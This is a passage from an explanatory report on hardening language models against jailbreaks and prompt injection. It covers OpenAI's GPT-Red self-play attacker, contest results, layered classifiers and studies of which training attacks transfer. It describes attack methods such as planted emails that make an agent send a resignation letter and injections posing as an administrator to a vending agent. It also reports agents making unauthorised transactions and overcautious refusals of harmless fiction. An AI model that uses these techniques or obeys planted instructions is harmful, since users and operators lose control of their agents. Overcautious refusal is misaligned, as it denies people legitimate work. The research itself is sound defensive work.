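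Robustness depended heavily on the verifier's size. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to two of the three attackers until the fourth round of retraining, while those with a hundredth resisted all three for 8,000 training steps in every round after the first. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a similar model can predict its mistakes more easily. The robustness carried over to attackers with new goals, but these attackers all came from the same family of models and wrote the same kind of solution.

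The helpful prover also wrote solutions that people could check more accurately in 45 seconds, though it solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution to make it easy to check.

### When an attack has to pass several components

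Adding a classifier can block most of the attacks that get past the rest of the system. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from their contest against different versions of their system. About 14% succeeded when the main model had only its own safety training, 2% when they added an input classifier, and 0.5% when they also added an output classifier.

How much a second classifier helps depends on whether it fails on the same attacks as the first. Two classifiers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they fail on the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues compared pairing their probe with an external classifier to pairing two external classifiers. All three had learned from similar data, but the probe and external classifier had less correlated scores and together stopped more attacks. A second component seems to add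 most when it works from different information, such as the main model's activations.

The way the components are combined matters too. If a lightweight filter sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, an attack can succeed by getting past the filter alone. Suppose the filter passes on 98% of attacks and the stronger classifier blocks 95% of those. Together they block 93%, less than the stronger classifier would alone. If either could block an exchange on its own and their failures were unrelated, they would block 99.9%. But if Anthropic's probe were the filter and could block exchanges on its own, the system would refuse more than 5% of all traffic. Combining the two components' scores recovers some of the lost protection, and on stored attacks Anthropic's probe and classifier did better together than the classifier alone.

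Attackers can also exploit gaps between components. The coded replies worked because neither of the original classifiers checked the whole exchange, and hardening each one separately might not have fixed this. In the contest to attack Anthropic's prototype, one apparent universal jailbreak relied on a software error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had detected the harmful reply.

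An attacker needs far fewer tries if they can work on one component at a time. Suppose one variation in 100 gets past each of two filters, and the filters fail independently. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs about 10,000 tries on average. One who can see which filter blocked each attempt, and can combine the two solutions, needs about 200. Developers therefore have a reason to hide which component blocked a request.

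To get past several components, attackers often have to disguise their requests more heavily, which can make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect by applying two of the attacks to difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. The automated attacks of 2026 largely avoided this drop in quality, so developers cannot rely on it for protection.

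## Hardening deployed agents against prompt injection

An agent that reads email, searches the web and edits files takes in text written by strangers, and any of it may contain instructions. The agent can't ignore every instruction it finds, because users often want it to follow the steps in a document. It has to learn whose instructions to follow while still finishing the user's task. Google and OpenAI have tried to teach this to widely used models by training them on attacks.

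### Google's early results with Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind ran adaptive attacks against Gemini and fine-tuned the model to resist them. Fine-tuning cut the success rate of replayed old attacks from 92% to 18%. But TAP, which revises its prompts in response to the model's replies, still succeeded 94.6% of the time when it attacked through a calendar tool that Google had left out of the fine-tuning. The two tests differ in more than whether the attacker could adapt, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. Even so, replayed attacks alone would have led Google to badly overestimate the model's robustness. Adding a warning to the prompt also helped, lowering the attack success rate to 6.2% in one test.

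Google still treats prompt injection as an open problem. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that developers cannot solve it once and move on, because agents keep gaining new abilities and data sources.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning to hijack the agent in the company's Atlas browser. The attacker could try a draft attack in a simulator and read the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders cannot see, before settling on a final version. In one demonstration, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI trained the agent on the attacks the attacker found and released the new version to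 all Atlas users. The company also said that prompt injection, like online scams, would probably never be fully solved.

### The 2025 prompt injection contest

OpenAI later tested its models on scenarios from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran in late 2025. Each scenario stops an agent partway through a task and gives the attacker one place to write, such as the body of an email or a comment in a code file. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involve tools such as email and banking, 15 involve programming, and 8 have the agent operate a computer through screenshots.

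The harmful action always resembles the work the agent is already doing. An agent sorting email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses the deadline. In nearly all the scenarios, the agent's final reply must also give no sign of what happened, since many users read only that reply. A program usually checks the action, and a language model scores the reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment.

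Contestants succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so contestants were not running out of attacks that worked. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families.

The contestants knew more than most real attackers would. They could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted message. That bound holds only for attackers no better than the contestants, and OpenAI soon had a better attacker.

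### What GPT-Red may change

OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, can edit one tool response or a small set of unprivileged files. For example, it might replace one search result while the agent is searching the web, or alter a market report the user has downloaded while the agent is making slides. It cannot edit a file such as AGENTS.md, where users leave standing instructions for coding agents, because a real outsider normally could not either.

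GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original text at the point of attack. Its task might be to make the agent leak simulated private data, run untrusted code or delete a directory. Programs and language models then check whether the attack follows the rules, and attacks that break them get no reward. The rules may require, for example, that a fake tool response match the format of a real one or stay within a set length.

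The checks on the defender can also make mistakes. In one exercise, a developer's instructions prohibited emojis and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the scoring program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often exploit ambiguities like this. A defender penalised for that reply might learn to avoid Chinese, which has nothing to do with security.

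### How GPT-Red tests its attacks

GPT-Red has a terminal and a tool for querying the defender. It writes a draft attack to a file and submits it. The tool inserts the draft at the chosen point, runs the defender from there, and returns what the defender did, often with judges' comments and the defender's token probabilities. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again, and it can also write programs that produce and test many variations at once.

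Wallace and colleagues tested whether this feedback helps a model that was not specially trained to attack. With the same number of queries, the model succeeded more often when it could revise its attack after each attempt than when it made each attempt independently. The advantage grew with the number of queries.

GPT-Red also learned to use the tool for systematic searches. In one exercise, the defender had to keep a PIN secret, and GPT-Red narrowed down the possibilities by dividing them into groups. If each query shows which of ten equal groups contains a four-digit PIN, four queries are enough to find it, while guessing one PIN at a time would take about 5,000 guesses on average.

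### The self-play loop

Unlike Self-RedTeam, where one model plays both roles, OpenAI trains GPT-Red against separate defenders. Each round has seven steps:

1. The system selects a task, with its conversation and files, and a defender.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what the attacker must achieve, and gives the attacker the information it is allowed to have.
3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender and submits a final attack. The system discards the trial runs.
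4. The system checks that the attack and the task are valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The system scores both players, using rules specific to the task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both players.

The game between the attacker and the defending agent is usually not zero-sum. If the agent stops working altogether, the attacker fails, but so does the agent, because it hasn't finished the user's task. The agent therefore has a reason not to abandon every suspicious task.

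Wallace and colleagues studied the loop on a smaller GPT-5-series defender, using direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. The attacker succeeded more often when it found a new technique and less often when the defender learned to stop it. The attacker began with simple attempts to override the instructions and later found more complex attacks, including one that imitates the defender's private reasoning so that the defender treats the attacker's text as its own.

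Training showed little sign of cycling through the same strategies. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly every saved version of the defender.

Self-play also produced a more robust defender than training against a prompted attacker that never learned, even when that attacker could query the defender. This is clearer evidence for training against an attacker that learns than the AdvGame and MAGIC experiments provided. However, most of the test attacks came from OpenAI's trained attackers, which may have favoured the defender that had trained against one.

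### Turning ordinary tasks into attacks

An agent needs practice resisting attacks in every kind of work it does, and writing thousands of realistic scenarios by hand would take too long. OpenAI instead reuses the tasks that teach its models ordinary skills. The system pauses a task when the agent is about to read outside content, and lets GPT-Red edit that content first.

The tasks include web searches, email and calendar services, programming, and functions supplied by outside developers. When OpenAI adds a new kind of work to its ordinary training, it can add attacks on that work too. It can also use the original task to check whether the defender finished what the user wanted.

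GPT-Red can also attack through images. It might plant instructions in an advertisement on a web page that the agent sees as a screenshot, or in a picture of a coffee shop receipt. If its image replaces one that the agent needs, the new image has to keep the facts required for the task. Otherwise the agent could fail simply because it lacked the information.

Direct injections use different exercises, with rules that a program can check, such as keeping a PIN secret or replying in a set format. OpenAI also includes some jailbreaks, but GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, images and multi-turn attacks.

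### Many defenders instead of one

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training only the attacker made this mode collapse more likely, and the resulting attackers did worse against unfamiliar defenders. Wallace and colleagues got more varied attacks by training the attacker against many defenders, especially ones that resisted different attacks. No single attack works on all of them, so the attacker has to find each one's weakness.

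To see whether the attacker adapted to each defender, the researchers trained an early version of it against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks that had worked on one defender against the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that it had. Training against several defenders is a more direct way to vary the attacks than the variety bonus in AdvGRPO, which had little effect on the attacker's habit of framing requests as thrillers. It is also much more expensive, and few academic groups have several strong defenders with different weaknesses.

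OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it against earlier models up to and including GPT-5.5. The training run was about as large as the reinforcement learning run for a production model and used more compute than any previously published safety training run.

According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red (2026), the finished attacker broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in OpenAI's copy of the contest, compared with 13% for human contestants. It also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, offer a newly ordered item worth over $100 for the same price, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases, so that users do not get access to its attack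 skills.

### How well GPT-5.6 resisted

OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. GPT-Red had already finished its own training, so the process was closer to the slower method of working in rounds than to co-training. OpenAI had used weaker versions of GPT-Red to generate attacks for several earlier models.

The table arranges the main results by how the test attacks differed from those in training.

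| Test | What was new | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | Stronger attacks from GPT-Red, unfamiliar collections of tasks, and all agentic coding | Resisted more than 50% in every test and up to 89% |
| Attacks written by contestants | Human attackers, but the attacks were old | Resisted 100% |
| Held-out exercise | Contest scenarios, with GPT-Red adapting its attacks to GPT-5.6 | Less than 4% of attacks succeeded |
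| Fake-reasoning attacks | Direct injections from an attacker that specialised in them | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The first result looks worse than the third, although adaptive attacks are usually harder to resist. The main reason is probably that the tests selected attacks differently. OpenAI sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and tested it on the stronger half. The held-out exercise averaged over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including the weak ones.

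The 4% is also a rate per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 15 would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. However, OpenAI ran the exercise without its products' extra safeguards, which would stop some attacks.

The coding result is the best evidence in the table that robustness carried over to a new kind of work. OpenAI left coding out of the attack training, and GPT-5.6 still resisted more than half of a set of attacks chosen partly for their strength. But the attacks still came from GPT-Red, and they may have used techniques that GPT-5.6 had already seen in training.

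OpenAI also reported in its announcement that the model's ordinary abilities were unaffected, and that tests for over-refusal gave no sign that the gains in robustness came from turning down legitimate requests.

### What the tests leave uncertain

GPT-Red supplied the training attacks and most of the test attacks, so GPT-5.6 may have learned to recognise features that GPT-Red's attacks share, even when the task or goal is new. The choice of attacker can matter a lot. In Google's experiments with teams of attacking agents, Gemini 4 Argon looked perfectly robust until an equally strong model attacked it.

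Contestants, not GPT-Red, wrote the attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted completely, but they wrote them for 2025 models and could not revise the attacks when these failed against GPT-5.6. Results from replayed attacks had misled Google in the same way. Wallace and colleagues themselves write that robustness is "far from solved".

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later test in which OpenAI gave agents a browsing task with no internet connection but with access to a simulated message board. Posts on the board encouraged the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol, the main version of GPT-5.6, followed these instructions 52% of the time, though it had failed less than 4% of the time against GPT-Red's indirect injections.

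OpenAI had repeatedly revised the message board test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of how often it would happen in ordinary use. But an agent that fails the test makes the same mistake as one that falls for a prompt injection, because it obeys text that its user did not write. GPT-5.6 had learned to avoid that mistake when the text resembled GPT-Red's attacks, but often made it when the text appeared to come from other agents.

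In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the coding agent, which adapted published jailbreaks, succeeded on all its harmful requests against GPT-5.6 Sol. This does not contradict OpenAI's results, because most of GPT-Red's training had been on prompt injections. But it suggests that learning to ignore planted instructions gives a model little protection against a user who asks for something harmful.

Unwanted instructions may also come from the agent itself. Willison (2026) discusses an OpenAI model that invented instructions for itself while summarising its earlier work, including some that gave it a new personality. This happened extremely rarely, in a training run that did not produce the final GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI saw no effect on the model's behaviour. GPT-Red can edit tool responses and files, but not the summaries that an agent writes for itself.

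### Newer models and outside tests

OpenAI continued the same training with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The model resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, about an 18-fold drop in the failure rate. It resisted 99.99% of direct injections. It engaged with the message board in 27% of runs, compared with 84% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and never followed the harmful instructions.

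Gray Swan tested both models on 1,810 attacks from its 2026 prompt injection contests. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one attack would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to work, these figures would correspond to success rates of about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt, a reduction by a factor of about 3.5.

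Astra therefore also improved on attacks that OpenAI had not generated, but much less than on GPT-Red's, as one would expect if part of the robustness is specific to the training attacker. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards switched on. The contest attacks were also written earlier, so the test does not show how well Astra would resist an outside attacker who could adapt to it.

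OpenAI has started to test whether robustness depends on a single attacker. In its jailbreak tests of Astra, half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. OpenAI also used multi-turn attackers that were quite different from those in training, and found that Astra resisted them better than earlier models did.

Anthropic's models have improved too. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the company's system card, reports that adaptive attacks on programming tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Mythos 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario.

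In results from February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's vulnerability to prompt injection depended heavily on the setting. In one of Anthropic's tests, VentureBeat reports, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. If every attempt in every scenario had the same independent chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%. So the model must have been easy to hijack in some scenarios and very hard in others.

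The same model did much better in a public challenge described by the programmer Simon Willison. People sent an email agent 6,000 attacks to make it reveal a secret, and none succeeded. The agent's instructions specifically prohibited revealing credentials or running commands because of anything in an email. A rule like that is easy to write for one known danger, but harder for an agent that handles many kinds of request. Willison thinks training has made prompt injections much harder to carry out, but he still advises against using an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

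The damage an attack can do depends largely on the agent's permissions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) recommends giving agents only the tools and access a task requires and having a person approve payments, data exports and destructive actions. OpenAI similarly advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites unless it needs to be logged in.

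Rules about when to ask for approval can also help when nobody is attacking. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, which included ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests. Adding instructions on when to stop and ask the user reduced that rate to 7.4%, and reduced GPT-6 Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%.

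## Which training attacks give protection against new ones

GPT-6 Astra's robustness to GPT-Red carried over only partly to other attackers. To get protection that carries over more fully, developers need to know which attacks to train on.

A defender might resist an unfamiliar attack for at least four reasons. The training attacks may have used so many techniques that the new one combines familiar ones. The training attacker may have been so strong that the defender could not stop it by learning to spot a few phrases. The new attack may closely resemble an old one. Or the defender may have become wary of a whole style of request, such as fiction, and will also refuse harmless requests in that style. If variety matters most, a developer should collect more techniques, and if strength does, build a stronger attacker. If the defender has only become wary, part of the apparent gain is over-refusal.

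### The same training with two sets of attacks

Markasserithodi and colleagues trained two defenders from Llama 3.1 8B, using the same procedure but different attacks. One learned from about 800 rewrites that CHASE's attacker had found by trial and error, and the other from jailbreaks collected from PAIR. The researchers then tested both defenders against five kinds of attack, using 100 harmful requests from each of two datasets. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores, from 0 to 1, where lower is safer.

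| Test attack | Original model | Trained on PAIR | Trained on CHASE's rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Persuasion prompts | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Training on CHASE's rewrites lowered the average score by 43.2%, and training on PAIR's jailbreaks lowered it by 28.6%. These averages understate the difference in transfer because they include PAIR, which was a new attack only for the defender trained on CHASE. On the four attack families that were new to both defenders, the score fell by 51% with CHASE training and 9% with PAIR training, so the defender trained on PAIR had learned to resist mainly PAIR itself.

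The defender trained on CHASE's rewrites improved less against PAIR than against TAP, AutoDAN or persuasion. Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute this to the way PAIR revises its prompt after each refusal, which training on single rewrites did not prepare the defender for. Ready-made PAIR prompts never succeeded against this defender, so revision clearly helps the attacker. But TAP also revises its prompts, and its score halved, so there must be another reason too.

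The translation attack became more effective on one of the two datasets. Its score rose from 0.040 to 0.115, and the defender's refusal rate on translated requests fell from 92% to 77%. The defender trained on PAIR got worse by about the same amount, so the more likely cause is the training procedure that the two defenders share. Markasserithodi and colleagues suspect that this procedure slightly weakened the model's safety training in other languages. Most of the translated requests still produced nothing useful.

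The defender complied with 44.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts on average. It answered 96% of questions about public figures' privacy and 76% of requests for definitions, but only 24% of prompts with figurative language and 16% of questions about the privacy of fictional characters. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of 10, its score fell from 7.42 to 5.50, with most of the loss in mathematics, science and the humanities.

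Markasserithodi and colleagues defend the refusals of fiction as a necessary trade-off for safety, citing an earlier finding that 98% of jailbreaks in circulation involve some kind of pretence. But that figure doesn't show what share of requests involving pretence are jailbreaks. If only one in 1,000 such requests is a jailbreak, a model that refuses them all rejects 999 harmless requests for every attack it stops.

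Wariness of fiction could also explain much of the transfer, since several of the test attacks often use fictional framings. It cannot explain all of it, because 27.8% of a set of handwritten role-play jailbreaks still worked. The researchers do not report XSTest results for the defender trained on PAIR, so we can't tell whether its robustness transferred less because it learned less about jailbreaks or because it refused less.

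They also ran two more rounds. In each, the attacker trained against the hardened defender, and the defender then trained on the attacks that succeeded. The average score was 66.1% below the original model's after the second round and 76.0% below it after the third. The attacker got answers more and more often, but they became vaguer and less convincing. These are large gains on attacks that the defender never trained on, but XSTest results are again missing.

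Markasserithodi and colleagues conclude that their attacker had found building blocks shared by many jailbreaks. That is possible, but they did not measure how varied either set of attacks was, and their attacker also had the advantage of practising on this model. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of training attacks matters, but it does not show which property of the attacks made the difference.

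### A larger set that gave a weaker defence

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment which suggests that more successful attacks do not necessarily make better training data. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small agent model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained one version of the model on each tool's successful injections and tested both versions against three attacks that neither had been trained on.

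| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks hijacked | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful injections | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked after retraining, worst of three attacks | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

PISmith was the stronger attacker and supplied more injections, but training against it produced the weaker defence. Its injections also covered twice as many practice tasks, so task variety did not help much either.

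The sample is only 40 tasks. If the two versions were equally vulnerable, a gap of at least eight tasks would still appear about one time in ten, treating the two sets of results as independent. The percentages are also much higher than they would be on ordinary tasks, because the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks worked when the model had no protection. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though the exception is a reason for caution.

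The researchers think the tools kept reusing the same tricks, such as telling the agent that it has already finished the user's task. Both tools have checks to encourage variety, but the checks compare wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that it could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. By the researchers' measure, both collections stopped gaining much variety early on. That would explain why PISmith's extra injections added little, but not why they made the defence worse, unless the smaller collection happened to contain more useful techniques.

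The attackers in AdvGRPO and some versions of Self-RedTeam had the same problem, which OpenAI reduced in GPT-Red by training it against many defenders.

The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful injections by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for finding a new one. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, that the action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made injections succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could revise their injections about 250 times hijacked at most 10% of the 40 difficult tasks, across three models. The retrained Qwen3-4B finished 64.95% of tasks when nobody was attacking, up from 61.86%, so the improvement in safety did not come from abandoning tasks.

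These results are impressive for such a small model, but PIPETTE changes both the attacks and how the defender learns to respond to them. An earlier paper from the same three universities, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how much the change in responses matters. It trained Qwen3-4B on fixed injections and successful ones from RL-Hammer, first with ordinary safe replies and then with replies that reason about whether the next action follows from the user's task.

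| Training | Success of unseen fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attack | Tasks finished when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Safe replies | 19.6% | 40.0% | 49.5% |
| Safe replies with reasoning | 4.2% | 27.5% | 54.6% |

Adding the reasoning reduced the success of unseen fixed attacks by more than the original training had, with no change in attack technique. Some of PIPETTE's success therefore probably comes from checking each action. An attacker can keep rewording an injection but cannot change what the user asked for, so a defender that compares its actions with the user's request relies less on recognising every new technique.

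In the version without reasoning, RL-Hammer's injections clustered around two templates, and the success rate of one unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7% after training. This resulted from mode collapse, according to He and colleagues. However, the average success rate across all the unseen fixed attacks fell, so even this narrow training protected the model against some new attacks.

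They also separately tested rewarding the attacker for new strategies. They divided the attacker's training into phases of 50 steps, trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each phase, and measured how often a family of attacks left out of training succeeded against it. That success rate rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the last without the reward, and fell from 50% to 20% with it. The trend favors the reward, but most of the improvement made up for starting 30 points higher, and the run with the reward finished only five points below the other run, at the level where the other had begun.

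An attacker's success rate is a poor guide to how many techniques it uses. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) tested prompt injections using a classification of 34 techniques, giving the attacker 529 tries per scenario. When the attacker kept improving one strong injection, it hijacked the agent in 67.0% of scenarios and used 20 techniques. When it worked through the whole classification, it succeeded in only 42.9% of scenarios but used 31 techniques. The first method is better for breaking an agent, but the second may produce better training data. Damianakis and Psounis have not yet trained a defender to test this.

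Training against attacks from one source can also leave a model more vulnerable to attacks from another. Damianakis and Psounis cite the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, where Anthropic reports that training the model to recognise injections in tool output made early versions more likely to obey instructions planted in text a user had pasted. The models had apparently learned to treat tool output with more caution and everything else with less.

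### New jailbreaks as combinations of old skills

Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that new jailbreaks mostly recombine old ideas. If so, it matters less that nobody can collect attack techniques that do not exist yet. They extracted the skills used in attacks from 32 papers published over two years, compressed these into a dictionary of basic skills, and asked whether skills from earlier attacks could account for later ones.

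He and colleagues adapted this method to prompt injection, and describe how such a dictionary is built:

1. A language model reads each attack and writes a short name and explanation for its strategy.
2. A second model turns each explanation into an embedding vector.
3. An algorithm finds a smaller set of vectors, the primitives, so that it can approximate each explanation by adding up a few of them.
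4. A language model names each primitive by summarising the five explanations most closely connected with it.

The third step minimises

$$\frac12\lVert X-VA\rVert_F^2+\alpha\sum_{j,i}|A_{ji}|,$$

where each column of $X$ is the vector for one explanation, each column of $V$ is a primitive, and $A_{ji}$ is the weight of primitive $j$ in explanation $i$. The first term penalises bad approximations. The second penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The primitives can be at most one unit long, since the algorithm could otherwise avoid the penalty by making them longer and the weights smaller.

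Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the primitives are role play, $(1,0)$, and an appeal to authority, $(0,1)$. With $\alpha=0.1$, an attack at $(0.8,\,0.6)$ gets weights of 0.7 and 0.5, so it counts as a mixture of the two. An attack at $(0.995,\,0.1)$ gets 0.895 and 0, so it counts as role play alone. Rewording an attack hardly changes its explanation, so it adds no new primitive to the dictionary.

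To see whether an attack is new, He and colleagues approximate its explanation with the primitives already in their dictionary. A language model then grades, from 1 to 5, how well the most important of these primitives account for the attack. For example, an injection that poses as a to-do item would score highly if the dictionary already had a primitive for disguising instructions as part of the agent's task.

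Dabas and colleagues found that small combinations of earlier skills explained unseen attacks well, and that the explanations kept improving as the dictionary covered more skills. Some improvement was expected, because adding a skill can never make the best approximation worse. Damianakis and Psounis report a similar pattern for prompt injection, where a typical handwritten template combines three techniques.

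A defender trained on known skills may not stop every attack that can be described in terms of those skills. KataGo had to learn a separate defence against each version of the ring attack, even though people see the versions as one technique. Dabas and colleagues therefore tested whether training on skills protects against new attacks. They trained a defender on varied combinations of skills, a method they call Adversarial Skill Compositional Training. The defender became substantially more robust to unseen attacks, including attacks spread over several turns, and over-refusal stayed low.

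Damianakis and Psounis also found that covering more skills mattered more than adding data. Robustness to unseen attacks improved with the number of skills covered, even when the training set stayed the same size. This is the best evidence that variety itself helps, because a larger training set cannot account for the improvement. If this result holds up, it would save developers a lot of work, because a defender that had learned the skills would not need to train on every combination of them.

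The hypothesis rests on attacks published by researchers who build on one another's work. People attacking a live system may behave differently. Damianakis and Psounis note that imitating the structure of a conversation, obscuring text and using social engineering are far more common in live attacks than in the curated collections. A model that resisted every combination of the known skills would also give attackers a much stronger reason to look for new skills.

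### Larger models and more computing power

Language models contain far more knowledge than KataGo, which might help them generalise from the attacks they train on. If so, robustness should transfer better in larger models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They turned most of the models into classifiers, for example for spam or film reviews, and attacked them by adding short strings to the text, using GCG and other methods.

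Size alone did not reliably protect models. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Model size helped more when combined with adversarial training. Howe and colleagues trained the classifiers in rounds, each with 1,000 examples. Larger models needed fewer examples to become robust, but more computation, because each example takes longer to process in a larger model. They also often did better than smaller models when the threat model changed after training. This supports the idea that broader knowledge helps a defender generalise, but sorting spam is much simpler than deciding whether to answer a question about chemistry.

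Howe and colleagues also compared what each side gains from more computation. They measured how much an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against a defender that has used a given amount of computation, $D$, on adversarial training. If the attacker's requirement is $A$, the relationship is roughly

$$A\propto D^{s}.$$

If the exponent $s$ is 1, a defender that doubles its computation forces the attacker to do the same. If $s$ is 0.5, a defender that uses 100 times as much computation forces the attacker to use only 10 times as much. The exponent was below 1 for every model size studied, so increasing both sides' computation by the same factor helped the attacker more.

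The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that if the trend continues, a large enough model could eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. They are extrapolating from models much smaller than today's best, and from attacks that only add strings. The two amounts of computation are also hard to compare directly, since the developer trains the model once, while the attacker needs more computation for each input unless one attack works on many.

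Adding training rounds gives the defender more examples of the same kind of attack. The exponent therefore describes the case where neither side changes its methods, and it could be quite different if the extra computation went into finding new techniques.

### Telling the explanations apart

Adversarial training protects better against attacks that resemble the ones it used. Training on PAIR cut PAIR's score by 79%, and in the MixAT experiments, training on persuasion prompts stopped persuasion attacks but not GCG. However, it is hard to tell in advance which attacks are alike. TAP is an extension of PAIR, yet training on PAIR cut TAP's score by only 11%.

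Attacks might instead be alike in their effect on the model. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* presents evidence that different jailbreaks work by suppressing the same internal feature, which the model uses to refuse. Training the model to refuse even when that feature is suppressed could then protect against attacks whose texts have nothing in common. A defender trained on PAIR's text may learn to recognise that text without the feature becoming any harder to suppress, which would explain why its protection hardly transferred to other attacks.

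The evidence is mixed on whether training against a stronger attacker gives better protection. PISmith broke twice as many tasks as RL-Hammer, but training against it gave a weaker defence. In AdvGRPO, a larger attacker gave better protection on WildJailbreak but hardly any more on DAN, and the defender answered fewer harmless prompts. OpenAI's learning attacker gave better protection than one that never learned, but it also kept finding new techniques, so the improvement may have come from the attacker's strength, the variety of its attacks, or both.

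A model can resist attacks by being overly cautious, even if it was never trained against an attacker. The version of MAGIC trained only on plain harmful requests resisted most WildJailbreak attacks, but it also refused half of the harmless prompts that looked like those attacks. A low attack success rate on a held-out family is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the developer also tests harmless prompts written in the same style as the attacks.

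One experiment could separate all four explanations. Researchers would prepare four training sets of equal size, two from a strong attacker and two from a weak one. For each attacker, one set would use many techniques and the other only a few. They would train a defender on each set and test it on two held-out attack families, one similar to the training attacks and one very different. For each family, they would also write harmless prompts with the same framing as the attacks.

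| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Variety of technique | The sets with many techniques protect better, even when the weak attacker wrote them |
| Strength of the attacker | The strong attacker's sets protect better, even when they use few techniques |
| Similarity of the attacks | All four defenders resist the similar family much better than the different one |
| Refusal of suspicious framings | The defenders refuse harmless prompts with the new framing nearly as often as attacks |

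More than one of these results could appear at once. None of the experiments above covers the whole design. Dabas and colleagues come closest to testing variety separately, because they held the amount of data constant. The CHASE comparison changes only the set of attacks, but the two sets may differ in variety, strength and similarity to the test attacks.

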